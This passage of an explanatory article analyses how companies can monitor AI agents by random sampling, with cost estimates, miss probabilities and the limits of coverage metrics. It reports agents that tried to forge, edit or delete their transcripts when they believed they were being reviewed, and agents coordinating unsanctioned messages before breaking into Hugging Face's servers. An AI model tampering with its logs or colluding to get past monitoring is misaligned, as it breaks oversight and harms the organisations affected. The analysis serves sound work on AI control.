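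The research-paper server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 2026, but submissions still rose. A limit per person can't control the total if more people submit, and it would work even worse on a registry where new accounts are almost free. At two skills a month, the ClawHub account that uploaded 314 malicious skills would have needed 13 years, but the attacker could have opened 157 accounts and finished within a month.

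### What a random sample can catch

If a company can't review everything, it can review a random sample. Suppose it checks a fraction q of its agents' actions, and n of the actions are violations that occur independently of one another. The chance that the sample misses all of them is

(1 − q)^n

| Share of actions reviewed | Chance of missing a single violation | Chance of missing all of 20 | Chance of missing all of 100 |
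|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.2% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 50% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

These figures assume the reviewer recognises every violation it reads. If it recognises only 80% of them, q in the formula becomes 0.8q, and the chance of missing all 20 violations at 5% coverage rises from 36% to 44%.

As with tiny payments, sampling suits frequent, small harms. If an agent keeps buying the same data twice, a company needs to find only one or two examples to correct its instructions, and the duplicate purchases it doesn't review cost little. Sampling works badly for a single catastrophic action, such as deleting a customer database that has no backup. A 5% sample misses that action 95% of the time, and a check made after the deletion can't restore the data.

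Irreversible actions seem rare enough to review in full. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on Anthropic's study, 0.8% of agents' actions, such as emailing a customer, are irreversible. If a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, it could review all 8,000 irreversible ones before they run and a random 5% of the other 992,000 afterwards.

- Reviews: 8,000 + 49,600 = 57,600
- Tokens at half a cent per review: $288
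- False alarms at a rate of 5%: 2,880
- Human follow-up on false alarms at $5 each: $14,400

The total is about $14,700, compared with about $255,000 for reviewing everything in the same way. Nearly all of the saving is people's time.

The 0.8% is an average, and about half of the agent activity in the study was software engineering, where people can often undo a change. For an agent that pays bills or writes to customers, the share of irreversible actions would be much larger. The actions also have to be sorted before review. If fixed rules wrongly labelled 2% of the irreversible actions as reversible, 160 of them would go into the sampled group, and about 152 would run without any review.

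The formula also assumes that violations are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose a company reviews 5% of its agents' sessions, and all 20 violations happen in one session. The chance of missing them all is 95%, not 36%. Reviewing 5% of actions from every session would be more likely to catch one of them, but the reviewer would see each action without much of its context.

### When a small sample would have been enough

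The Hugging Face attack did enormous damage through many actions by many agents. About 1,200 agents took part in the message board. If OpenAI had reviewed the reasoning of a random 1% of the agents in the test, it would have had about a 1 in 170,000 chance of missing all 1,200.

Reviewing a sample could also have caught the problem early. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there. A 5% sample would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of them, and agents didn't begin breaking into Hugging Face's servers until more than two days later. The reviewer would have had to read transcripts while the agents were still running, because some ran for days, and recognise unsanctioned messages as a serious problem.

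Sampling is therefore more useful against catastrophes than the table's single-violation column suggests, as long as many smaller violations come first. It doesn't have this advantage when an agent with a valid password deletes a database without warning.

METR also used sampling to check whether its transcripts were complete. It picked 100 random messages from the board, tried to find the agent that wrote each one, and concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, it found that nine of the agents had at some point received assignments that came, directly or indirectly, from a single coordinating agent. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, but even 15% would mean that one agent had a lot of influence.

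A random sample can also reveal kinds of trouble that a search for known warning signs would miss. OpenAI's first set of 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in, and it left out most of the agents on the board. A company can split its budget between items that look risky and a random sample. It can also use the random sample to estimate how common a behaviour is, which Hall and Thompson found AI reviewers do well.

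Gujarat's auditors became more honest under a system that included unannounced checks, but agents may not react the same way. The ExploitGym agents believed that a model would read their transcripts, and many responded by trying to forge, edit or delete the transcripts instead of giving up on cheating. This was one incident, involving agents with impossible tasks, so it may not be typical. But a company that tells its agents it checks a sample of their work should keep the logs where the agents can't reach them. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems.

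### If the tokens become affordable

Sampling may be temporary. AI reviewers are getting cheaper, cascades reduce the cost further, and OpenAI already reviews every interaction with its staff's coding agents. On this view, a company will soon be able to have a model review almost everything.

The earlier figures support this for many kinds of action. Reviewing an action is worthwhile when

chance of harm × loss × share of harm caught > cost of the review

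Suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a loss. With one AI reviewer and a 5% false alarm rate, review costs about 26 cents per action, including the cost of people checking the flags, so it pays for itself only if the loss would exceed about $27,000. Adding the second AI reviewer from the earlier example lowers that threshold to about $3,000. A company would then have good reason to review many actions that it would previously have sampled or ignored.

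If models reviewed nearly everything agents do, people's attention would become the scarce resource. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's argument that making people approve every action creates friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic wants more monitoring after release instead. It sells agents, so it benefits when customers are interrupted less, but its own experiment with swapped commands supports the point about approvals. Monitoring still needs people to follow up on the flags.

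A company can ration human attention without reducing the share of agent actions it reviews. Suppose its agents take 100,000 actions a day, and a model reviews them all and flags 0.2%. Two employees share the 200 flags and have almost five minutes for each. A year later, the agents take 460,000 actions a day. The model still reviews them all, but the same two employees now have 920 flags and about one minute for each.

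The company could respond by raising the score at which the model flags an action, so that each flag again gets five minutes. More harmful actions would then go through unflagged. In either case, the company could truthfully report 100% coverage in both years, and its spending on tokens might have gone up. An outsider would learn more from the number of flags each employee handles in a day, the time spent on each one, and how many planted violations the employees catch.
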